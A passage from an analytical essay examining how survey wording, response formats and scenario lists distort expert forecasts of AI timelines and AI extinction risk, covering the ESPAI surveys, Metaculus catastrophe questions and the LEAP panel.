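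The gap is a problem for how AI Impacts uses the part-whole rule, which it applies to causes as well as deadlines. If naming a mechanism raises the answer, the answer to the specific question can't serve as a minimum for the general one. The conclusion holds here only because the broad question itself had a median answer of 5%.

### The list against the blank

The inconsistency between the two formats is larger. Respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9% on the list question, but gave human extinction or permanent disempowerment a mean of 16.2% on the broad wording of the direct question. The list answers should have been higher, because almost anyone would call extinction or permanent disempowerment extremely bad, and "extremely bad" also covers other disasters. The list question also assumes that HLMI arrives, which should raise the risk further for anyone who thinks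 more capable AI is more dangerous.

Grace and colleagues note that the medians are close and suggest that most of the "extremely bad" answers may be about extinction or disempowerment rather than milder disasters. The means don't support this. The mean probability of extinction or disempowerment is almost twice that of "extremely bad" outcomes, a category that should include both, so the two means can't show what share of that category they make up.

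Partition dependence predicts a gap in this direction, because an extremely bad outcome is one of five options on the list but one of two in the direct question, where it either happens or doesn't. If the direct question and the last option on the list described the same event, the linear formula would fit both means with a weight of 0.24 on the equal split and an average belief of about 5.5%. The decision analysts' answers about their society's membership implied almost the same weight.

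The 2022 survey doesn't fit this result. Its means were 14% on the list and 15.7% in the blank, which imply a weight of only about 0.06. Between 2022 and 2023, the average for the list fell by 5 points, while the average for the blank hardly moved. Both formats stayed the same, so the partition can't have caused the change. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the survey and invited authors from more conferences. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original conferences held views very similar to the rest, but the new order could matter, since people reach the direct question only after other questions about AI, including some about its dangers.

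The medians were equal, so the higher mean with the blank seems to come from a minority who gave much higher answers, perhaps including people who write 50% when they mean "I don't know". If the blank had pulled everyone a little toward 50%, the median should have risen too. On the list, someone who answers 50% has to take those points from four other outcomes, and may notice that she doesn't want to.

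The same people answered both questions, and AI Impacts has published the anonymized responses, so a researcher could count how many people gave the narrower event a higher probability. That count would be better evidence than any comparison of averages.

### Seven causes and a total of 132%

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* can also be used to check whether answers to separate questions add up. For each possible cause, it asks whether that cause would be responsible if a global catastrophe happened this century. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by the series' author, defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. Each cause has its own yes-or-no page, so the probabilities don't have to total 100%.

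The forecasts for the individual causes add up to 132% in one compilation. The total is 111% using more recent copies of the pages on AI, nuclear war, biotechnology and "other risks", which also show the current forecasts for the remaining causes.

| Cause | Compilation | More recent forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 34% | 25% | 468 |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 22% | 272 |
| Biotechnology | 27% | 22.8% | 225 |
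| Other | 21% | 20.6% | 33 |
| Natural pandemic | 11% | 9% | 77 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% | 10% | 283 |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | 2% | 183 |
| Total | 132% | 111.4% | |

A total above 100% can be coherent because a catastrophe can have more than one cause. If an AI system designed a pathogen or started a nuclear war, a forecaster could reasonably count the result under two headings. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* also pointed out that more than one catastrophe could happen by 2100, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060.

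If no future involved more than two of the causes, a total of 132% would require 32% of the futures with a catastrophe to involve two, and a total of 111% would require 11%. An overlap of 11% seems easy to believe, given how many ways AI could contribute to the other disasters. An overlap of 32% is a lot, though not absurd for a period that runs to the end of the century.

Using medians can also push a total past 100%. Suppose three forecasters each give 50% to two of three causes and nothing to the third, and each leaves out a different cause. Each forecaster's probabilities total 100%, but the median for every cause is 50%, so the medians total 150%. Averages don't have this problem. Earlier copies of four of the pages show mean forecasts of 40.2% for AI, 30.3% for nuclear war, 29.4% for biotechnology and 18.5% for climate. These means total 118%, compared with 93% for the medians of the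 same four questions, so the use of medians doesn't explain the excess.

The total could exceed 100% partly because different people answered the different questions. About fourteen times as many people forecast AI as forecast "other". If people choose to forecast the dangers that worry them, the answers to each question will skew high, and the total can pass 100% even though nobody contradicts themselves. On the climate page, the mean is 18.5% and the median is 5%, so a minority must have given very high answers, and they may be people who chose the question because climate change worries them.

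The forecasts also show some sign of unpacking. The series began in 2018 with five causes, and natural pandemics and "other" came later. In the compilation, the original five total exactly 100%. The exact match is a coincidence, but it leaves no room for a natural pandemic, a supervolcano or anything else outside the five, and forecasters gave those possibilities 32% once they had their own questions. The students in the fault-tree experiment similarly left too little for "all other problems". In the more recent forecasts, the original five had dropped to 82%, which leaves 18% for everything else, still less than the 30% that the two later questions received.

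The worst case for these forecasts assumes no overlap, the same forecasters throughout, and a pull toward 50% on each page as the only reason the total exceeds 100%. The linear formula can't describe this case, because a pull strong enough to produce a total of 132% would keep every answer above 6%, and nanotechnology got 3%. The log-odds formula can, with a weight of about 0.24 for the compilation and 0.08 for the more recent forecasts. Removing the pull lowers AI's share from 34% to about 29% in the compilation and from 25% to about 23% in the more recent forecasts. Even on these assumptions, partition dependence changes the figure for AI by less than the forecasters changed it between the two dates.

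Any remaining error carries over into other numbers. Metaculus has published estimates of the risk from each cause, which it calculated by multiplying the overall chance of a catastrophe by that cause's share. If the overall chance were 10%, shares that total 132% would yield seven risks adding up to 13.2%. Anyone who treated these as the risks of mutually exclusive events would overstate the overall danger by nearly a third.

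### Dietterich's objection and AI Impacts' reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted careful analysis of specific risks and doubted that most respondents were doing it.

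The complaint about assuming that HLMI will exist applies to the five-outcome question, which requires even respondents who doubt this to answer as if it were true. The three direct questions don't make that assumption, and their answers were as high or higher, so the headline result would probably have been similar without it.

His broader point, that asking about extinction promotes the idea of extinction, is harder to dismiss. Katja Grace answered in the same article that it is important to find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a good reason to ask the question, but asking it could still change the answers.

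AI Impacts defends the survey more fully in its account of the methods. The invitation called the topic "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents received $50, so that people with no strong feelings had a reason to take part. Before the survey went out, the team had test respondents think aloud as they answered, to learn how they understood the questions. Half of the respondents rated everyday concerns such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

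The last figure limits how far dropouts could have skewed the result. Even if the least worried 5% had all left early, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the direct question, AI Impacts calculates that the median would still be 5%. The larger gap is the 85% of invited researchers who never took part, including Dietterich. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why, and two of the 12 who used it mentioned consequences they expected from such research, but 12 people are too few to support a conclusion. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines provide better evidence. Their median on the direct questions was 5%, the same as the whole group's, so a crowd of committed worriers can't have produced that number.

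Dietterich's objection concerns how the questions affect the people who answer them, rather than who answered. AI Impacts' main evidence on this is that four versions of the question got similar medians. The versions differ in their assumptions, deadlines and causes, so their agreement shows that the median is not very sensitive to those. But every version mentions human extinction and asks for a percentage. If either of these raises the numbers, it raises them in all four versions, so comparing the versions could not reveal the effect. A test would need to give a random half of the respondents a list whose last option read only "extremely bad", with no example.

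AI Impacts also considers whether people write 5% when they mean something tiny, as the answers of the graduates who switched from percentages to "1 in X" might suggest. Grace argues that someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be clumsy attempts to express tiny probabilities. Her argument is convincing about rounding, but less so about people who have only a vague sense that the risk is low and look to the form for a number, since they have no precise figure in mind to round.

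Her other argument is that if examples matter so much, people who have thought more about the subject should give lower answers, because they should have come across more examples of rare events. But on the direct questions, those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that worry may have led people to think about it more. The paper's figures for the five-outcome question can't be used to test the argument because they conflict. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a probability over 10%, which would put their median above 10%, but another table gives their median as 5%.

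Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained to Scientific American that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. This is a fair criticism of vague questions, since forecasters can hardly analyze a risk without a mechanism. But the one version that did name a mechanism, human inability to control AI, got the highest estimates.

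## Why do forecast dates for advanced AI depend on what is held fixed?

ESPAI respondents also said when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Those with the fixed-years format gave the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Those with the fixed-probabilities format gave the number of years until they expected "a 10% probability of HLMI existing" (AI Impacts, 2022), and likewise for 50% and 90%.

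Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers from 2023.

| Format | Median answers for HLMI, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Fixed probabilities | 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20, 90% within 50 |

People who filled in dates put an even chance of HLMI 20 years away, and people who filled in probabilities put it 40 years away. (The 40 was originally a typing error. The other questions used 50 years, and AI Impacts kept the mistake so that later editions would match.)

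These dates are outdated as forecasts. The 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, and AI has already done so. More recent forecasters also expect HLMI sooner. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030, though for AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task, which excludes physical work. The old answers are still good evidence of how question format affects answers, because respondents were randomly assigned to formats.

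### How much later are the fixed-years answers?

| Edition | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50% chance in 40 years | 30% chance in 40 years |
| 2022 | 50% chance in 29 years | 50% chance in 46 years |
| 2023 | 50% chance in 17 years | 50% chance in 34 years |

*The 2016 figures are medians of the raw answers. The others come from curves averaged over all respondents who had that format.*

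*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) also compared the formats in the 2016 survey, controlling for respondents' region, gender, seniority and citations. The fixed-probabilities format shortened the expected wait for HLMI by about 29%, though the data are consistent with anything from almost no difference to a wait half as long. The later, larger surveys leave much less doubt.

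The fixed-probabilities and fixed-years formats gave dates 17 years apart in both 2022 and 2023. That gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast for HLMI moved closer between those editions, a change that got a lot of attention. The change was not an artifact of the format, because the date came 11 years closer in both formats, from 2051 to 2040 with fixed probabilities and from 2068 to 2057 with fixed years.

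The format also affects comparisons between ESPAI and older surveys. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and AI Impacts modeled its own question on theirs. Earlier surveys of this kind used fixed probabilities, so only half of the ESPAI respondents answered in a comparable way. Comparing the combined ESPAI forecast with those surveys would make AI researchers look more cautious than their predecessors partly because of the format.

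The effect is less regular for narrower milestones. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the two groups' medians can be compared for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. For 17 of them, the median date one group gave for a 50% chance was also a year for which the other group gave probabilities. The second group's median probability for that year was below 50% for eight tasks, exactly 50% for six and above 50% for three.

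The difference is much clearer at high probabilities. For 16 tasks, the median date for a 90% chance matched one of the years listed in the fixed-years question, and the fixed-years group gave less than 90% for 14 of them. People who gave dates gave AI a 90% chance of folding laundry as well as a shop worker within 10 years, while people who gave probabilities put that chance at 55%. Only 24 to 52 people judged each task, so any single comparison is unreliable, but noise is unlikely to explain 14 out of 16.

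The gap between the two groups also varied by occupation. In 2016, both gave a 50% chance that AI could replace truck drivers within 10 years. For AI researchers, one group gave a 50% chance within 50 years, while the other gave only 10% for the same period. In 2023, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043. About 85% of the respondents who were asked for dates said the chance would reach 50% by that year or earlier.

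Like AI experts, workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, gave later forecasts when they had to state probabilities rather than dates, according to AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*. AI Impacts calls the evidence "modest", gives no figures for the workers and had not seen the bias outside its own tests, which all concerned AI. However, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues cite earlier forecasting research in which the two formats also produced different answers.

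### What could cause the difference?

Respondents may treat the listed years as a range and infer that the milestone lies between 10 and 50 years away. This would make their forecasts later for near milestones, as with the laundry, but should make them earlier for distant ones. The range can't be the main cause for full automation of labor, the most distant milestone, because fixed-years answers are later there too. In 2016, people who gave dates put a 10% chance of full automation at 50 years away, while people who gave probabilities put the chance by then at only 3%.

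The listed probabilities may matter too. A respondent asked for dates at 10%, 50% and 90% will probably choose a best guess and then place the other two dates around it. People usually place them too close together, as the financial executives did with their stock market forecasts. That would explain why the dates for 90% come so soon. But it should also make the dates for 10% too late, and for HLMI the 10% date was earlier than in the other format, at 5 years instead of 10.

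Respondents who expect HLMI never to arrive have no year to give in the fixed-probabilities format, but few seem to have said "never" outright. "Never" counted as 100 million years, and the mean date for a 90% chance of HLMI in 2023 was about 457,000 years away, so at most one respondent in 200 can have had that value. The same calculation gives a maximum of about one in 100 for full automation of labor.

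Doubters could also have left the question blank. The question skipped most often in the survey asked when AI researchers would be automated, and about 10% of those who saw it left it blank. Suppose the same share had skipped the HLMI question and all of them expected HLMI very late or never. Including them would move the median to roughly the 56th percentile of the dates people did give, which is too small a shift to raise it from 20 years to 40.

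This leaves a larger group who may have adjusted their answers to fit the question. A respondent who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI never comes cannot truthfully give a date by which it is 90% likely to have arrived. If she assumes the researchers are asking when HLMI will come if it ever does, all three of her dates will be too early.

Another possibility is that people start near zero in either format and stop adjusting too soon. Starting from zero years gives dates that are too early, while starting from 0% gives probabilities that are too low, and so later forecasts. This fits the direction of most of the differences, including those for full automation of labor, but it is only a conjecture. A survey could test it by asking for the probability that HLMI will *not* exist in 20 years. If people stop adjusting too soon, they should put this probability too low, and so give earlier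 forecasts than people who answer the usual question.

### From three points to one date

Calculating a headline forecast such as "50% by 2047" takes several steps that respondents don't see. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the method, which the 2016 and 2023 editions also used.

1. The analysts turn each person's answers into three points, each made up of a number of years t and a probability p.
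2. They fit a smooth curve F to those points. It comes from the gamma family, in which two adjustable numbers set the shape of the curve and its scale in years. They choose the two numbers that minimize the sum of (p − F(t))² over the three points.
3. They average everyone's curves, year by year.
4. They read off the year in which the average reaches 50%.

A curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points, and the probabilities beyond those points depend on which family of curves is used. For a respondent who gave the median fixed-probabilities answers from 2023, the table compares the best-fitting gamma curve with the best-fitting lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve.

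| HLMI arrives | Her answer | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Within 5 years | 10% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| Within 20 years | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| Within 50 years | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| After more than 100 years | | 0.6% | 2.8% |

The gamma curve fits her answers better, but both curves put the 50% point at 19 or 20 years. Their tail probabilities differ by a factor of about five, and she gave no estimates for either tail.

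A typical fixed-years respondent's forecast depends even more on the choice of curve, because her highest answer is a 50% chance within 40 years. The gamma and lognormal curves both reach 50% at about 39 years, but the gamma reaches 90% at about 110 years and the lognormal at about 170. The curves also supply probabilities for the near future. The 2023 survey's combined forecast included a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, four years ahead, although half of the respondents had given no probability for anything sooner than 10 years. For the typical fixed-years respondent, the gamma curve gives about a 4% chance within those four years and the lognormal about 2.5%.

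### Does the choice of curve change the headline?

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers and found that most of the gamma fits were acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. One respondent thought there was a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Least squares allows this because it penalizes a gap of five percentage points equally everywhere, although moving from 94% to 99% changes the odds much more than moving from 50% to 55%. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead, which penalizes errors near 0 and 100% more heavily.

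He also replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. Neither change had much effect on the combined forecast. This is reassuring about the headline year, but not about the tails of any one person's curve.

The method of combining individual answers matters more. Suppose five researchers give HLMI by 2040 probabilities of 2%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. For 2100 they might say 10%, 80%, 95%, 99% and 100%, with a mean of 77% and a median of 95%. A median curve therefore starts below a mean curve and later rises above it. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted.

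| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 results from averaging. Some respondents' curves for FAOL stay near zero for centuries, and a mean can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of the curves are near zero. The typical respondent did not expect anything like that date. By 2100, the probabilities for FAOL formed one cluster near zero and another near 100%, and neither a mean nor a median describes two clusters well.

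Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. The median's main advantage is that it gives the same curve whether one combines the probabilities given for each year or the years given for each probability. With the mean, the two methods give very different curves, because a handful of "never" answers can push the average year hundreds of thousands of years into the future.

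The pooled row in the table also combines two questions, which accounts for much of the shift from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski weights HLMI and FAOL equally because he regards them as two ways of asking the same thing. He worries that separate results let readers choose the one they like. Of the seven articles he found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

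### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

| Edition | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The order of the dates is as puzzling as the gap between them. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. In 2016, some respondents put an even chance of automating AI researchers 50 years away, while others put an even chance of automating all tasks 40 years away. The response format can't explain this, since AI Impacts used both formats for both milestones. Among people who gave dates in 2023, the median was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

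Grace and colleagues don't know why forecasts for tasks and occupations differ, but they suggest several possible explanations. One is that people may understand an occupation as more than the tasks it contains. For instance, they may picture physical work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks. A survey could test this by defining both terms, or by asking some respondents only about work that needs no physical handling. If the gap disappeared for such work, how respondents understand "occupation" would be a good explanation.

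Respondents may also think about adoption when asked about feasibility. The wording for both milestones included "Think feasibility, not adoption", but "full automation of labor" easily suggests a world in which nobody works. A separate question about when employers will have replaced everyone would help respondents distinguish the two. Those who had been mixing them up should give earlier feasibility dates once they can give the adoption date separately.

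Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues undisrupted. This could explain some of the gap, but a rough calculation suggests it can't explain most of it. In 2023 the median probability within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Suppose full automation is impossible if science suffers a major disruption. To explain the whole gap, respondents would have to put the chance of 20 undisrupted years at only 2/30, or about 7%, and few AI researchers can believe disruption is that likely.

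The most promising explanation is that respondents worked through a list of jobs before forecasting FAOL. At the end of the list, they named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and forecast when that would happen. In 2016 the median forecasts for this occupation were 50, 100 and 200 years at the three probabilities, and those for FAOL were 50, 90 and 200. Respondents seem to have thought of the hardest job they could and used its date for all jobs. Nothing prompted the HLMI group to look for the hardest task.

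If the list causes the later date, the earlier date may still be the distorted one. "Every task" includes the hardest task, and people who never think of it will answer too early. But choosing a job because it seems hard to automate may make the obstacles look larger than they are.

AI Impacts could separate several of these explanations by independently varying whether the question asks about tasks or occupations, whether it includes the list of jobs, and whether it includes the assumption about science. The 2,488 people who answered one of the two questions in 2023 would have been enough for about 310 people in each of the eight resulting versions. If people who saw the list before forecasting HLMI gave dates near those for FAOL, the list would be responsible for the difference, however they interpreted "task".

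### Asking whether before asking when

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute used a two-step question in LEAP that deals with the problem of "never". Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Then, assuming this would happen, they gave the year it would happen. In this question AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms very good professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

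According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of advanced AI before 2100. Assuming it arrives, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Someone who doubts that AGI will ever come can now say so in the first step and still give honest dates in the second. But the dates leave out the doubt, so anyone who wants an overall forecast has to put it back:

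P(AGI by a given year) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by that year, if before 2100).

If we treat the medians as one person's answers, the overall chance is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% in about 2057, so 2050 is roughly seven years too early as the even-odds date.

The two steps don't remove the other effects of format. Panelists answered the first step with a probability for a fixed year and the second with years for fixed probabilities, so any bias in either format can still affect the results. The cutoff at 2100 also groups people who expect AGI in 2110 with people who think it will never arrive. To measure how much the new design changes the answers, the institute would have to ask a random part of the panel an ordinary one-step question.

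The same survey contains another pair of questions, one fixing the date and the other fixing the length of task AI can do. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of human expert work, before an AI system's success rate drops below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. But when the institute asked when AI would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030. The experts may have expected progress to slow at least fourfold after 2026, or they may not have noticed that their two answers implied this.

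## What do lists of AI scenarios and impact levels do to forecasts?

We can learn little about what life with AI will be like from the date of a single milestone, so LEAP also includes descriptions of whole futures. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
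|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's, but few new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make fast but not revolutionary advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
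| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any American home as fast as most people | Do it anywhere in the world and fix the plumbing too |
| Cars | None can drive everywhere a person can | Robotaxis can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

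The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. A capability counts only if AI costs no more than a human professional and is about as reliable.

Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would pick each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress". In summer 2025, the experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 14% and the public 26%.

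### Is the slow scenario slow enough?

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, because it describes AI that she considers close to general intelligence or already there. Someone who expects AI to stall has no matching option, and the list may lead everyone else to treat the slow scenario as the least progress possible. Bouchard would have made the slowest option a future in which AI progress is modest or more or less stops.

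She pointed to household robots as an example. Forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032, while the slow scenario has robots loading dishwashers by 2030. The comparison is loose because the scenario's robots need a predictable home and some human guidance.

Connacher Murphy, the LEAP paper's first author, replied below Bouchard's post that "best matching" covers people who expect less progress than the slow scenario, since slow would still be the closest of the three. Murphy thought the panelists were sophisticated enough to understand this. A longer list would also make the survey more tiring and lower the quality of the answers. The designers had tried versions with a section on current capabilities. Some panelists, unlike Bouchard, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

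Murphy is right that the phrase closes the logical gap, because every possible future now belongs to one of the three options. But people can know which option covers a stalled future and still judge that future less likely because no one described it. Expertise offers little protection against this, as Fox and Clemen found with decision analysts.

Progress in AI has since made the slow scenario look less ambitious, at least for software. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR found in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts about three hours. Success on half of all eight-hour jobs no longer seemed far off. Even if the slow scenario turns out to be an accurate minimum, it could still have influenced people's answers in 2025.

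### What one version of the list can't show

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, defended the question on different grounds. He argued that respondents gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them evidently didn't think it required too much. He also argued that a large effect should produce a mismatch with answers to other LEAP questions, where people could report very low expectations, and he saw none.

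Bouchard replied that Tereick could have defended the question whatever the result. If respondents had given the slow scenario 95%, he could have said that the framing had not swayed them. She is right, because a low share for the slow scenario could mean either that the panel really expects fast progress or that the list has raised its expectations. Tereick's comparison with other questions is better evidence, but those questions cover particular technologies or social impact, so the comparison could reveal only a very large effect. He conceded that the designers could have added an option for progress that falls short of all three scenarios.

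Adding that option for a random half of the panel would be a direct test. Partition dependence alone would produce a modest change. If the weight on an equal split is 0.25, as the decision analysts' answers implied, the linear formula puts the experts' underlying predictions at about 20% for rapid progress, compared with their stated 23%, and about 26% for slow progress, compared with their stated 28%. With a fourth option for stalled progress, the answer for rapid progress would fall to 21%, and the answers for slow and stalled progress would total 32%. Any larger change would suggest that the list also affects what people expect, as Bouchard fears.

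The expert sample alone was too small to reveal a change of two percentage points. The middle half of the experts' answers for the rapid scenario ranged from 10 to 30%. With that much spread, comparing two halves of the 339-person panel would reliably detect only differences of at least four or five points. The public sample of about 1,400 could reveal a difference of about two and a half points.

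Murphy and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they had tested the order of options and the default values in the forecasting interface and planned to test wording. They promised to report the results on order and defaults later. The institute's summaries of its eighth and ninth waves, from spring 2026, contain no results from any of these tests.

### A share of votes is not a probability

The wording of the scenario question caused another problem, with how to interpret the 23%. Respondents predicted a share of votes, but Murphy and colleagues first reported it as a 23% "chance" of rapid progress. Bouchard illustrated the difference with a volcano. Suppose someone asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted since 2025. Almost all of them will say yes if it has and almost none if it hasn't, so the share will be near 0% or 100% even if the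 chance of an eruption is 51%.

With AI progress the panelists will probably disagree, which complicates matters further. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to pick the rapid scenario. If it doesn't, she expects 10% to pick it anyway. She could then defend any of three answers:

- 10%, the share she considers most likely
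- 20%, her probability that progress will be rapid
- 25%, the average share she expects, which is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10%

LEAP scores single-number predictions by squared error, so her best answer is 25%. But the scoring gives her little reason to work this out, because her expected penalty in squared percentage points is 900 if she answers 25%, 925 if she answers 20% and 1,125 if she answers 10%.

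To get from a predicted share s back to a probability p, an analyst would need to know the share a that she expects if progress is rapid and the share b that she expects if it isn't:

p = (s − b) / (a − b).

| Expected share for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share if it is not | Probability behind a prediction of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 85% | 10% | 17% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
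| 60% | 23% | 0% |

The last row describes someone who is certain that progress won't be rapid but expects 23% of the panel to say it was. LEAP did not ask for a and b, so nobody can calculate the experts' probabilities from their predicted votes.

The blogger titotal took up Bouchard's point and persuaded the institute to correct the paper. By 2 December 2025, the paper stated that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change in its announcement of the survey.

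The correction fixed the description of the results but couldn't change the answers forecasters had already given. One of LEAP's forecasters said in the discussion of Bouchard's post that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. The paper also described a vote share as a chance, so other respondents probably confused the two as well. The 23% is therefore likely a mixture of predicted vote shares and probabilities.

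The institute worded the question indirectly because nobody can check objectively whether progress was "rapid", but it can survey the panel in December 2030 and reward the people who best predicted how it votes. It could instead have asked for the probability that each scenario will win the vote, and it could have scored those answers too.

### The same scenarios in a survey of economists

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues showed the three scenarios to 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for AI capabilities in 2030.

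| Average answer | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, predicted share of votes | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists, probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters in the economists' survey, probability | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public in the economists' survey, probability | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a much lower figure than the LEAP experts did. The wording could explain this, because someone who thinks rapid progress is unlikely may still expect a fair number of people to vote for it. But the groups also consisted of different people, who may have held different views.

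A later LEAP wave helps distinguish between these explanations. In February 2026 the panel answered a shortened version of the economists' survey. The median expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, and the middle half of answers ran from 10 to 30%. The median and middle half had been the same in the summer of 2025, when the experts predicted the scenario's share of votes. The results may have matched because most experts had treated the earlier question as one about probability, or because the experts became more optimistic about AI in the meantime and the new wording hid the change. The superforecasters' answers, however, rose, with the middle half going from 5 to 19% in the earlier survey to 10 to 28% in the later one.

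Forecasts clearly depend on who is surveyed. The median economist on the LEAP panel gave the rapid scenario 20%, twice as much as the median economist in the other survey. The surveys overlapped in time, though some economists in the other survey answered as early as October.

Neither survey tested Bouchard's objection, because both offered the same three scenarios. The economists' survey does have a useful check that the LEAP question lacked. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of economic growth under each scenario, and also for an overall forecast with no scenario assumed. The overall forecast should be close to the average of the others, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. For growth around 2030, the economists' medians were 2.0% a year after slow progress, 2.6% after moderate progress and 3.3% after rapid progress. Weighted by their average probabilities, these come to

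0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%,

which is exactly their median overall forecast. The agreement is partly the researchers' own work, since they contacted participants whose answers conflicted and let them revise. They report that the revisions made little difference to the combined forecasts.

This check can detect inconsistent answers, but not a list that misleads people consistently. If the scenarios made rapid progress seem more likely than it is, a forecaster could raise her overall growth forecast to match and still pass the check.

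An error in the scenario probabilities would have a limited effect on the growth forecast. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one raises the weighted forecast by only 0.13 points. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the economy of 2050 mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

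### Six levels of impact

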